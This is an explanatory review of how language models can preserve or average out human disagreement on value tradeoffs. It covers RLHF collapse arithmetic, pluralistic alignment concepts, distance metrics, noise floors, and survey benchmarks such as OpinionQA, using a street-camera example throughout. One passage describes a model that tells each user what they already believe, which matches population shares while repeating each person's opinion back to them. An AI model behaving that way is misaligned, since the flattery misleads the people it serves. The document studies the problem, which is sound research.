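# Measuring whether language models preserve or average out value tradeoffs

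## What it means to preserve or average out a value tradeoff

A value tradeoff is a choice in which serving one value means giving up some of another, so a person's answer shows how they weigh the two. Privacy conflicts with security when police want to read private messages, and honesty conflicts with kindness when a friend asks about a bad cake they baked. People settle such conflicts differently, and one person may settle them differently from case to case. When language models answer these questions, they can preserve the variation found among people or average it out. Averaging out, or flattening, means replacing varied ways of weighing values with a single answer, whether the majority's, a midpoint or a vague compromise. The opposite error is caricature, which makes groups differ more than the real people in them do.

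People differ in how they choose between liberty and security. In the World Values Survey, a long-running international series of interviews, interviewers told respondents that most people consider both important, then asked which they would pick if they had to choose. Gloss (2024), in *Dilemma: Freedom vs. Security*, compared the answers from five countries. In the United States, 69.5% of respondents chose liberty, compared with 43.2% in Germany, 40.7% in the Netherlands, 35.3% in the Czech Republic and 30.1% in Slovakia. Answers also differed by age, but not in the same direction everywhere. In the Netherlands, 26.2% of respondents under 30 chose liberty, compared with 45.1% of those aged 50 and over. In Slovakia, the figures were 35.9% and 27.8%.

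Variation with the situation is harder to see in a survey, because each respondent usually answers a question once. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, borrow a method from psychology that makes it visible. In an earlier experiment by Yoon and colleagues, participants chose what a speaker would say about someone's cake, poem or presentation when the speaker wanted to be informative, to be kind, or both. Speakers with both aims turned to indirect phrases, such as "not amazing" for a cake that deserved one star. The psychologists' model scores each possible remark with a weighted sum:

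total utility = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation

Self-presentation here means how well the remark conveys the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants the listener to see. On a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information), the mix that best fit the human answers was 0.49 when the aim was to inform and 0.37 when it was to be kind.

### Three senses of averaging

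"Averaging" can refer to three separate operations, and a model may perform any of them without the others.

One way to average out a value tradeoff is to merge different people's views, by collecting judgments from many raters and training the model towards the answer that best suits them as a group. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this treats human variation as noise when it is information. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that people often describe fitting the average preference as democratic, although it smooths over legitimate differences between individuals and groups. How far training has this effect is a separate, empirical question.

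A model can also apply one fixed weighting of values to every case. This weighting could be that of a single, very rigid person rather than a merger of many people's opinions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any such scheme suppresses real conflicts by putting arbitrary weights on values that have no common measure. This is one side of an old philosophical dispute, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Value Pluralism* (2006). Monists hold that there is one ultimate value, such as well-being, to which liberty, friendship and the rest contribute, while pluralists hold that there are several and that none reduces to another. For a pluralist, even the right choice can leave a remainder, a loss that the better option doesn't make up for because the chooser gave up a different kind of thing.

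Pluralists can still hold that values are comparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability, the lack of a common unit, from incomparability, where no relation such as "better than" holds. Many pluralists accept incommensurability and say that people compare values using practical wisdom, a trained judgment about particular cases. Critics reply that this faculty seems mysterious until someone explains how it works. Monists need not expect a constant exchange rate between goods either, since extra amounts of a good can add less and less value. The hundredth camera on a street presumably adds less security than the first. A weighting that never changes is therefore suspect on both views, though for different reasons.

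The remaining sense concerns wording. An answer such as "the city should balance safety with respect for privacy" commits to nothing and hides the fact that someone will lose. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) contrasts this smoothing-over with what it calls signalling, which means telling the user openly that reasonable values conflict. A real compromise, such as "cameras at the station only, with footage deleted after a week", is a policy with visible gains and losses that people on both sides can argue about.

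Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish moral pluralism, which concerns disagreement among people, from "moral multidimensionality", the influence of many context-dependent considerations on a decision. They treat these as separate problems, and a model may handle one well and the other badly.

### Five models and one street camera

Suppose a city asks whether to install street cameras. Sixty per cent of residents put security first and want the cameras, while 40% put privacy first and do not. Five language models receive the same question many times. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so each answer is a new sample and may differ from the last.

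| What the model does | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | The majority's choice | The minority, and the size of the split: 51% or 99% support would look the same |
| Always proposes "some cameras" | A hint that there are two sides | Both positions that residents actually hold |
| Says yes in 60% of samples and no in the rest | The shares | The reasons, and any sign of the other view within a single answer |
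| Sets out both positions | Both views and the reasons for them | The shares, and a decision |
| Changes its answer with the stakes | Attention to the case | The disagreement between residents who face the same case |

Whether "some cameras" is a fair settlement depends on what residents think of it, which the 60–40 split doesn't show. If nearly everyone ranked it second, it might be the best policy on offer. But it satisfies nobody if privacy-minded residents object to any camera and the others think a few cameras are useless. The model that says yes in 60% of samples has a different weakness. It may give two neighbours opposite advice on the same morning, even though nothing about them or their street explains the difference.

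The model that responds to the stakes looks the most like a thoughtful person, but a change of answer does not prove that its weighting has changed. For example, a model might give security a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4, and score each site from 0 to 10 for the security that cameras would add and the privacy they would take away. At a railway station with a security gain of 8 and a privacy loss of 5, the weighted scores are 4.8 and 2.0, so the answer is yes. Outside an addiction clinic with a gain of 2 and a loss of 9, they are 1.2 and 3.6, so the answer is no. Both answers come from the same weights. To rule out a fixed weighting, a tester would need answers that no single pair of weights can fit, such as a yes at a gain of 4 and a loss of 5 alongside a no at a gain of 8 and the same loss. Even that would show only that something beyond the two scores affected the answer, which might be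 a good reason or an accident of phrasing.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues name three ways a model can represent diverse values, and much of the later research uses their terms.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or in one response that combines them. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Overton coverage is the share of these positions that a single written answer represents.
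- **Steerable pluralism:** when a user asks for a particular perspective, group or value, the response faithfully reflects it. Steerability is the degree to which a model manages this, and it extends to requests for a particular weighting of values.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model is as likely to give each answer as the people in a named population are. Distributional agreement is the closeness of the match.

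The camera models show that a model can have one of these kinds of pluralism without the others. The model that answers yes in 60% of samples has distributional pluralism but not Overton pluralism, since no single answer mentions the other side. Always setting out both positions gives the second model Overton pluralism, but it lacks distributional pluralism because every sample gives both positions and no resident answered "both". A model that answers yes by default could still argue the privacy case faithfully on request, which would make it steerable without either of the other two kinds of pluralism.

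Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, observed such a split in real models. They asked 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to two versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. The base version had only learned to continue text, while the chat version had been trained further to be a helpful assistant. They drew five answers per question and had GPT-4 sort them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base version's answers took one side. Most of the chat version's were "both", and the average word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that Overton pluralism had risen while distributional pluralism fell. The chat answers were also about eleven times as long, which left more room for a second view. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports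 the view that ordinary assistant training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long conversational answers typically include a few perspectives. But the "both" label is a lenient test, since an answer can mention two sides and still omit a third, or give one of them only a cursory line.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe another way a model can satisfy the distributional definition but fail its purpose. A camera model might agree with whoever is asking. If every resident reveals their view and asks once, 60% of the answers will be yes and 40% no, exactly matching the city's split. But each resident will hear only their own opinion repeated back, and only a researcher who collects all the transcripts will see the variation.

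### Whose tradeoff, and which people

A claim that a model preserves variation is incomplete until it specifies a reference population, the group of people whose answers the researcher compares with the model's. For example, the World Values Survey also asks whether a government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas. In IHSN's online catalogue of survey data, about 32% of 1,000 respondents in Cyprus said in 2019 that it definitely or probably should (*World Values Survey*, 2023, Cyprus page), compared with 66% of 2,596 in the United States in 2017 (*World Values Survey*, 2024, United States page) and 86% of 1,200 in the Philippines in 2019 (*World Values Survey*, 2024, Philippines page). These percentages come from raw counts, without the weights needed for national estimates, but the gaps are very wide. A model that always says yes would agree with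 most respondents in the Philippines but disagree with most in Cyprus.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works, distinguishes three kinds of reference: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by traits such as age or religion. A model can match the whole without matching its parts. If the camera city has two equal districts, one 90% in favour and the other 30%, the city-wide figure is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. A model that swaps the two districts' opinions also arrives at 60%, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points in each district. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point with a hypothetical pair of groups. Dividing the population more finely leaves fewer respondents in each subgroup, which makes the subgroup's true shares less certain.

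To get answers for a particular group, researchers often use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as age, country or politics. An example is "Answer as a 68-year-old shopkeeper who lives by the market square." The shopkeeper is invented, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a plausible persona as equivalent to a sampled respondent. A thousand varied personas show something about what the model can produce, but they can't be used to estimate how many such people live in the city or what those people think.

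### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Once there are shares for the model and for the reference population, a single number can express how far apart they are. Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P and Q are the two sets of shares and y runs over the possible answers. A TV of 0 means that the sets are identical, and 1 means that they have no overlap. For the model that always says yes, the shares are 100% yes and 0% no, against 60% and 40% among residents, so

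TV = ½ (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4.

In plain terms, 40% of the model's answers would have to change for the shares to match.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) compares each set of shares with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y)/M(y))

The inner quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as P gives high shares to answers that are rare in M. It becomes infinite if it is used to compare a model and a population directly and one of them never gives an answer that the other does. Comparing each with the midpoint avoids this, and with base-2 logarithms JS runs from 0 to 1. For the model that always says yes, JS is about 0.24. Some researchers, including Sorensen and colleagues, report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which here is about 0.49. The same mismatch can therefore appear as 0.4, 0.24 or 0.49, so figures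 from two studies are comparable only if both used the same measure.

### When a single answer is the right one

Some questions have a correct answer, such as whether burglaries fell during a trial of the cameras, and a model that reproduced the public's mistaken guesses in proportion would be less accurate. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish these questions from those with several reasonable answers. They warn that a badly drawn Overton window leads to false balance, in which a fringe claim receives the same standing as a well-supported one. Uniform answers are also faithful where people agree. If 98% of residents opposed cameras in public toilets, a model that nearly always said no would be averaging out very little disagreement.

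Other cases require a single outcome, whatever people think. The city must either put up the cameras or not. *The Specification Trap* opposes fixed weights but concedes that a system has to choose one course when it acts.

Matching public opinion does not make an answer right. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. Wu and Bodhwani accordingly separate learning what people believe from deciding how to act on those beliefs. There are also arguments against building in a single morality. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that designing AI around one moral doctrine would impose it on people who reasonably reject it, and Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, cite philosophical arguments that reasonable disagreement rules out a definitive answer key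 for moral questions. Neither position amounts to relativism, because someone can believe that several values are real and that several weightings of them are defensible, and still think some answers are plainly wrong.

A single verdict can also show the conflict. If the council installs the cameras, the loss of privacy still counts, and a model that recommends installation can describe that loss and identify the residents it will affect.

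## What a score can and cannot show in principle

Suppose a developer trains a model on the judgments of the camera city's residents, 60% of whom want street cameras, and a tester then compares its answers with the residents'. Arithmetic is enough to show that training can turn the 60–40 split into near-unanimous answers, and that several common scores either improve when this happens or don't detect it.

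### How training turns 60% into 98%

Developers often tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. A penalty keeps the tuned model close to its starting version, the reference model.

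The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the margin r_A − r_B that fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Putting 0.41 back into the formula returns 60%, so the reward model still contains the split. The split disappears in the next step, when the developer looks for the model that maximises

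expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β is the strength of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two answers this gives

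odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With equal starting odds and a β of 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the tuned model picks A about 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 and calculate that a β of 0.1 turns an 80–20 split into 99.9999% to 0.0001%. Real training runs may stop short of this optimum, though experiments have found the same narrowing in tuned models.

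The result also depends on how often the reference model gives each answer. If it gives A only 1% of the time, the same calculation puts A at about 37%, even though most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues show that the model's shares match the raters' only if β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, which is not true of any real language model across all prompts.

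Researchers disagree about what causes the distortion. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes the model towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this. The formula supports the second view of the collapse itself, because without any penalty the model chooses A every time, even when the split is 51–49. But a stronger penalty only pulls the model back towards its reference version, whose shares come from earlier training and may be unrelated to the raters' preferences.

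Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into one term that rewards variety and another that rewards closeness to the reference model. If the variety term has a weight of 1 and the starting odds are equal, a 60–40 split stays 60–40. They got the best results from a weight between the usual value and 1, because answer quality fell when variety was too high. They also note that favouring the majority can be useful when disagreement is just error. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that disagreement was noise.

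### When one reward pools people who differ

With two options, the reward model preserves the split and tuning exaggerates it, but with three or more, the reward model can change which option ranks first even before tuning. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when raters' choices depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. This is common. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that raters gave differing scores in 85.3% of cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins a comparison with another.

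For example, the city might choose between cameras everywhere, cameras only at the station, and no cameras. Suppose 60% of residents rank the options in that order, while the other 40% rank station-only cameras first, no cameras second, and cameras everywhere last.

| Option | Against everywhere | Against station only | Against none | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
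| Station only | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| None | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

"Station only" gets the highest reward, although 60% of residents prefer "everywhere" to it. With a third option available, the same training method favours a compromise instead of the majority's choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda counts, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another result, that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. The outcome therefore depends on how developers collect their data.

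Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers the benefit to 80% of users by 1 point each and raises it for the other 20% by 10 points each. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning the grants. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They do not conclude that average benefit is always the better target, since using it can let a small group with extreme preferences determine the outcome.

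Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this missing information can reduce average benefit. They assume that each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry formula, with benefits scaled from 0 to 1. If the formula multiplies differences in benefit by 5 and each rater makes one comparison, then for any training method, some population could have had about 2.5 times the average benefit it gets. Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF that treats the choice of answers as a game between two players, comes close to the best possible guarantee. But a method with this guarantee can still fail to preserve people's disagreements. In the two-option camera case, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, Nash learning also answers yes every time.

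A more direct reply is to use several rewards instead of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score A above B equals the share of raters who prefer A. In the camera city, a function that scores pro-camera answers higher could have a weight of 0.6, and one that scores anti-camera answers higher could have a weight of 0.4. The developer would tune a separate model on each function, then either sample from the models in those proportions or show users both answers. The paper proves that 25 functions are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, regardless of the number of raters.

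On four datasets, sets of two to four reward functions had a lower error than any single reward that always sides with the majority. Such a reward has a squared error of at least 0.4² = 0.16 on a 60–40 question. The comparison favors the sets, because a single Bradley–Terry reward can return exactly 60% if its margin is read as a probability. An always-majority reward is a fairer stand-in for a tuned model, which would give the majority's answer nearly every time. However, Halpern and colleagues measured calibration on the reward functions and did not tune a full set of models to test whether their answers kept the same shares.

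### Scores that reward averaging

Some scores are best when a model averages out disagreement, even if the tester has excellent data on what people think. One common method is to draw residents at random, compare the model's answer with each of theirs, and count the matches. If 60% of residents say yes to a question, a model that always says yes matches 60% of them. A model that says yes in 60% of samples matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A tester who chooses between the two by accuracy will pick the model that never gives the minority's answer.

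Under squared error, the midpoint scores best instead, even if nobody chose it. If half the residents rate cameras 1 on a five-point scale and half rate them 5, a prediction of 3 is off by 2 for everyone, so the average squared error is 4. Always predicting 1, or always predicting 5, is exactly right for half the residents and off by 4 for the rest, so the average is 8. Sampling 1 and 5 in equal proportions also gives an average of 8.

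Proper scoring rules avoid both problems. These are scores for probabilities that are best, on average, when the stated probability equals the true share. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given to "yes" and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Another is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever answer the person chose. Lower is better for both. In the camera city they compare with accuracy as follows:

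| Model's probability of yes | Accuracy of sampled answers | Average Brier score | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.240 | 0.67 |
| 98% | 59.6% | 0.384 | 1.58 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.400 | infinite |

Accuracy keeps rising as the model moves towards a single answer, while the other two scores are best when the model's probability is 60%. Those two scores differ clearly between 60% and 98% but barely between 60% and 50%, so it takes many human answers to detect a small mismatch. Testers also have to apply them to the model's probabilities. If they instead treat each sampled "yes" as a probability of 100%, the Brier score becomes the error rate, and always giving the majority's answer again gets the best score.

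Wu and Bodhwani suggest using both rules as extra checks, and warn against relying on correlation with survey percentages. Suppose 50%, 60% and 70% of people say yes to three questions, and a model says yes 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though each of the model's percentages is 40 points too low.

### What a small distance can hide

Total variation distance (TV) does compare the shares themselves, but for a whole population it can miss errors within groups, as with the model that swapped the two camera districts' opinions. Flattening and caricature can produce the same perfect overall score. The table compares all three errors for two equal groups, using Wu and Bodhwani's figures of 80% and 20% for the share of each that chooses option A:

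| Model | A in group 1 | A in group 2 | Overall TV | TV in each group | Group 1 minus group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | +60 points |
| Flattened | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Caricatured | 95% | 5% | 0 | 0.15 | +90 points |
| Reversed | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.60 | −60 points |

Measuring TV in each group detects all three errors but does not show which one the model made. A TV of 0.15 could also come from a model that gives 65% and 35%, which makes the groups too similar. The difference in the last column distinguishes flattening from caricature, so a tester has to report it separately.

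A model can also have a small TV and still leave out an opinion. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people split 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers, and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The TV is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. A model that splits 80%, 10% and 10% has the same TV and keeps all three answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is more sensitive to the omission. It is about 0.057 for the first model and 0.015 for the second, though both figures look small on a scale from 0 to 1. Log loss is infinite if even one person gives the missing answer. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking rare answers separately instead of relying on one overall distance.

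### How answers go together

Even if a model matches the exact share of people who give each answer, on every question and in every group, those shares don't show how one person's answers fit together. This matters for value tradeoffs because the combination of measures someone accepts shows how they weigh privacy against security. Suppose two cities ask residents whether to install street cameras and whether to let police read private messages, and each measure gets 50% support in both cities. In one city, half the residents put security first and accept both measures, while the other half put privacy first and reject both. In the other, everyone will give up some privacy but not all of it, so half accept only the cameras and half accept only the message-reading.

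| | Yes to both | Cameras only | Messages only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided city | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Bargaining city | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model that answers each question independently | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Each measure has 50% support in all three rows, so comparing the rows one question at a time always gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0. When we compare combinations of views instead, the TV between the two cities is 1, the largest possible, and the model is 0.5 away from each. For either city, half of the model's simulated residents hold a combination of views that nobody in that city holds.

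Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for this kind of failure using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They compared two ways of making a small model, phi-3, answer like members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives: prompting it with a persona, and fine-tuning a separate version on posts from online forums for each group. On single questions, the fine-tuned versions came closer to the share of people giving each answer. The persona prompts did slightly better on the correlations between questions, but neither method came close to the human pattern. The correlations compare the groups' average answers, so they show whether groups that favour one thing also favour another, but not whether any one simulated person has a believable set of views.

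Models can also err by making answers to different questions too closely related. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which simulated philosophers' answers were more strongly correlated across questions than those of real philosophers. This resembles caricature of individuals, since each simulated person is more consistent than real people are.

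Simple statistical baselines show that matching human answers on single questions proves little. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) includes a baseline that draws each answer at random from the human shares for that question, independently of the other questions. Among the baselines, it matches the human shares best but the correlations between questions worst. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical tool, reproduces both the shares and the rank correlations in human data without a language model. A language model that cannot beat the copula on these measures adds nothing to the human data.

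Testing combinations requires the model to answer several questions as the same simulated person. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) applies a known statistical result that separately specified probabilities for each answer given the others may not fit any single distribution. Asking about cameras before messages can then produce a different mix of residents from asking in the reverse order. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) instead trains on whole questionnaires, then adjusts the simulated respondents to match separately predicted shares for each question.

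Pairwise calibrated rewards have the same problem. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same pairwise shares. Their method finds one mixture that fits those shares, which may not be the actual one.

### Disagreement or indecision

A model that says yes to cameras in half its samples may be reproducing an evenly divided city, or it may have no basis for preferring either answer. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that spread-out answers can reflect real disagreement or unsupported uncertainty. On a single question with a 50–50 split, TV is 0 in both cases.

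Questions that split people less evenly help distinguish a model that has learned the disagreement from one that is merely undecided. If 50%, 80% and 98% of residents say yes to three proposals, an undecided model will be near 50% on all of them, with total variation distances of about 0, 0.3 and 0.48. A tester can also tell the model more about a person. In the divided city, everyone who refuses message-reading also refuses cameras, so when a model that has learned the disagreement is told that someone refuses message-reading, its probability that they accept cameras should drop from 50% to nearly 0%. A model that stays at 50% has at best learned the overall percentages.

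The human figures are ambiguous in the same way. Half the residents may firmly support cameras and half firmly oppose them, or every resident may be torn and answer differently from day to day. A survey that asks each person once gives 50% in both cases. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot distinguish them either, because it fits one wavering rater who picks A six times in ten just as well as a population in which 60% always pick A. Gölz and colleagues therefore describe the reward model as representing a "mythical" user, whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. Asking the same people again would show whether the variation is between people or within each person's answers.

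### How much distance is only noise

Two samples from the same distribution rarely have identical shares. TV can't be negative, so when the true distance is 0, these random differences can only raise it. With n independent draws, an answer's sampled share differs from its true share p by about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on average. For five equally common answers and 100 draws, the average error per share is about 0.8 × √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.032. Adding the five errors and halving the total gives an expected TV of 0.08. If the human shares also come from a sample of 100 people, the expected TV rises by a factor of √2 to about 0.11.

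| Answers in the true distribution | 100 draws against exact shares | 100 draws against 100 people | 1,000 draws against 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, split 60–40 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Five, equally common | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Ten, equally common | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The figures follow the general rate in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020). The error grows with the square root of the ratio of answers to draws, so quadrupling the draws halves the noise. Guarantees that hold for every distribution are much looser. With five answers and 100 draws, a guarantee that *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend, 2012) builds on applies only once the TV reaches 0.5, so a direct estimate is more useful for tests of this size.

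Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. A model that reproduced the human distribution perfectly on 200 five-answer questions would still have an average TV of about 0.11 with 100 draws and 100 people per question, and adding questions would only make that misleading figure look more precise. Drawing more answers from the model helps up to a point, but even with unlimited draws, the noise from 100 human respondents would leave an average TV of about 0.08. This noise is why comparisons with small subgroups are so uncertain. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports a similar limit on its own score, where sampling variability with 263 human respondents keeps even a perfect model from reaching the maximum.

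Squared error has the same kind of floor. Halpern and colleagues show that a perfectly calibrated set of rewards still appears to make errors when only a few people rate each pair. With four raters and a true split of 60–40, the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4/4 = 0.06. A tester can estimate this floor from the human data by randomly splitting the respondents in half and measuring the distance between the two halves' ratings, adjusting for each half being smaller than the full sample.

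An opinion can also be missing from a sample by chance. If a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 draws will not include it. For an answer it gives 10% of the time, the chance is below 1 in 30,000, so if an answer never appears in 100 draws, that is strong evidence that the model gives it less than 10% of the time.

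## Comparing a model's answers with opinion surveys

A common way to test for averaging out is to give a model questions that pollsters have already asked thousands of people. Researchers turn each question into a prompt with lettered options and find what share of the model's answers goes to each option. The human shares come from the survey, usually weighted to correct for over- or underrepresented groups. Researchers then measure the distance between the two sets of shares for each question and average it across questions.

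Suppose the camera question offers "A. Install them" and "B. Do not install them". Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If "A" has a probability of 0.72, "B" has 0.08 and all other tokens together have 0.20, the tester drops the others and rescales, which gives 0.72/0.80 = 90% for the cameras and 10% against. The total variation distance (TV) between this split and the residents' 60–40 split is 0.3. The discarded 20% may include the first word of a refusal or of "It depends", so the test measures only the model's choice among the listed options.

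### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, the dataset that most later work follows. Its 1,498 questions, on topics such as privacy, guns and health, come from polls by the US-based Pew Research Center. They used token probabilities to compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups.

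Many survey answers have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". TV ignores it. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" and one that always says "not at all" both have a TV of 1. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers must move, on average, to turn one set of shares into the other. Their score for a question with N options is

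score = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

so 1 is a perfect match. In this example, "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, while "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

Even the least typical of the 60 groups was closer to the US public than any of the models. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, matched the public less well than the untuned davinci. Its score for similarity to political moderates was 0.705, compared with 0.792 for davinci.

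On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues then adjusted each political group's answer shares so that the group's most popular answer dominated. On contentious topics, the model's answers resembled the adjusted shares for liberals and moderates. A test that compared only the most common answers would have rated the model highly representative of Democrats, even though many Democrats disagree with those answers. The arithmetic of feedback training predicts this pattern, but the comparison cannot isolate the cause because OpenAI's models differed in more than one step of their training.

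Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one model from the AI company Anthropic and scored the similarity between its answers and each country's as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. The model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

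One question poses a simple value tradeoff, asking whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.7% in Turkey and 83.1% in Russia chose it. Another question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model put 67.3% on "depends on the situation" and only 0.8% on "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose. The model averaged out disagreement in both cases, by choosing one side almost every time on the first question and by favoring a noncommittal option on the second.

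### One set of answers, three scores

The two datasets use different formulas, which can disagree about which of two models is better. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reprints an OpinionQA question about how much priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. "A top priority" got 53.8% of answers, "an important, but not a top priority" 34.0%, "a lower priority" 8.2% and "should not be done" 3.9%. Three imaginary models would score as follows:

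| Model's answers | TV (lower is better) | OpinionQA score (higher is better) | GlobalOpinionQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "a top priority" | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Always "important, but not a top priority" | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 25% on each option | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

OpinionQA's formula scores a model that always gives the most popular answer higher than one that spreads its answers evenly, while GlobalOpinionQA's formula scores the even spread higher. Always giving the most popular answer removes all disagreement, yet a model that does this here scores 0.79, which sounds like good agreement.

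OpinionQA's formula can score hedging even more generously. When the last option is a hedge such as "neither", the formula places it midway between the others. Suppose half the public agrees with a statement, half disagrees and nobody says "neither". A model that always says "neither" has a TV of 1, the worst possible, but its OpinionQA score is 0.75, the same as for a model that always agrees. A reader can therefore interpret a score only by comparing it with the scores of models that always give the same answer, spread their answers evenly or always hedge on the same questions.

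### Newer models and more countries

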